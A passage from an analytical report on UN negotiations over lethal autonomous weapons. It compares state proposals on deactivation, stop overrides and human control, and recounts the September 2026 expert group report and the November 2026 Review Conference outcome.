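- States would take feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene, as the rules on attacks require.

The clause on deactivation draws on the 1996 mines protocol and would not protect the ambulance, since the munition still serves its purpose as long as the radar is working. The clause on intervention is much more useful. The American delegation presented it as a response to the concern, raised by Ireland and others, that a long time could pass between a human judgement and the weapon's effects. The clause describes a stop override more explicitly than Ireland's text because it mentions cancelling an individual engagement.

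The word "feasible" weakens the clause. If a military has bought munitions without a radio link, cancelling an engagement is not feasible once they are in the air. The clause would be effective only if states also had to consider feasibility when they design and buy weapons.

China wanted to move the duty to the development stage and have developers build in appropriate means of deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". This would help with radios, which engineers can add far more easily during development than after delivery. China also pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose contact. But "as needed" leaves the decision to the developer's government. China also wanted to delete the limits on duration, geographic area and scale, which would matter most for a weapon nobody can stop.

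The proposal fits China's earlier position. In 2022 China suggested prohibiting only weapons with all five of the characteristics that the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) lists as lethality, full autonomy with no possible intervention, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effects and uncontrolled evolution. A munition that nobody can call back would fall outside the ban if its software did not keep changing after activation. A munition with a self-destruct timer would also fall outside it, if a timer counts as a means of termination.

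Several states cared more about a cap on the number of engagements, which the chair had removed from the list. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it restored, while Denmark welcomed its removal. A cap is less demanding than a stop override because it works without a communications link. But Norway wanted weapons to need some kind of reauthorisation after reaching the cap, which would let people check the results before a shared fault caused many more wrongful attacks.

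The proposals would treat the same weapon very differently. Suppose a state wants to use a radar-hunting munition with a 30-minute timer, no radio link and good maps of the search area:

| Proposal | Would the munition be acceptable? |
|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Yes, because the timer is enough for the measure on deactivation |
| Chair's September wording | Yes, if people determine beforehand that the attack will be lawful |
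| Ireland | No, because nobody can act on a new judgement during the search |
| Norway | No, if changing circumstances could require a new judgement |
| United States | Yes, if a radio link is not feasible |
| China | Yes, if its developers see no need for a human stop |
| Israel | Yes, if its use complies with the laws of war |

These answers concern only the wording on deactivation, intervention and human control. The munition would still have to meet every other rule on attacks, and Israel and the United States consider those rules strict enough.

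### What the group adopted

Formally, the group adopted its report by consensus on Friday, 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that day so that delegations could finish in the evening, but *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, dates the agreement to Saturday. It reports that 128 countries backed the text.

Some of the changes are clear from a statement Turkey made hours before the adoption, recorded in a United Nations transcript. Turkey referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text, so the new word order had prevailed. It also mentioned a measure on mission parameters, by then numbered 36D, which had remained in some form although China and the United States had objected to it three days earlier.

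These statements do not show whether the deactivation measure or Ireland's capacity clause survived. Turkey mentioned neither, and nor did In den Bosch when he presented the report the following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement of control and human judgement, a specification of how people exercise them, and "relevant measures". That description would fit a text equally well with or without a duty to keep weapons stoppable.

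Delegations appear to have cut the text substantially. Austria complained that the outcome was well below its expectations, that important paragraphs had disappeared, and that a few delegations had made changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. It did not identify the missing paragraphs, but the numbering supports its complaint. Within three days the list of measures had moved from paragraph 38 to paragraph 36, while the characterisation of the weapons was still in paragraph 25, so delegations must have deleted or merged at least two paragraphs between those two passages. Even before that, Switzerland had warned that states had already reduced the practical measures considerably, perhaps too much.

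Even if both clauses survived, they do not yet bind any state. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control. It added that "must" in the text reflects only duties each state already has. A state that wanted to field a munition without a stop override could adopt the same reading.

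The agreement still matters for the next stage because delegations that later oppose a provision will have to explain why they accepted it in September. Russia, China, the United Kingdom and Austria all welcomed the consensus, though they want very different things from it. Austria called the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiations, while Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

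### The Review Conference of November 2026

Many states supported a treaty before the conference opened. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that called for completing the elements of an instrument, according to the Lieber Institute. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text, 66 of them parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

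A majority can pass a General Assembly resolution, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Austria had argued in September that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes, and it wanted the conference to authorise negotiations on a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

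The legal news site Jurist reported that the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. By then, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

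The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the compromise for delaying a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

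Both assessments are defensible. Elaborating an instrument is a more definite task than formulating elements, the group's previous task, and states may find it easier to agree on a precise rule about deactivation if they do not yet have to accept it as binding. But the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also block a binding protocol in 2028, and they can weaken the text in the two years before then.

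A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and a framework would have only political force. Companies are already choosing the radios and software for the next generation of munitions. A government that buys ten thousand of them without a data link in 2027 will have a strong reason in 2028 to oppose any rule requiring one.
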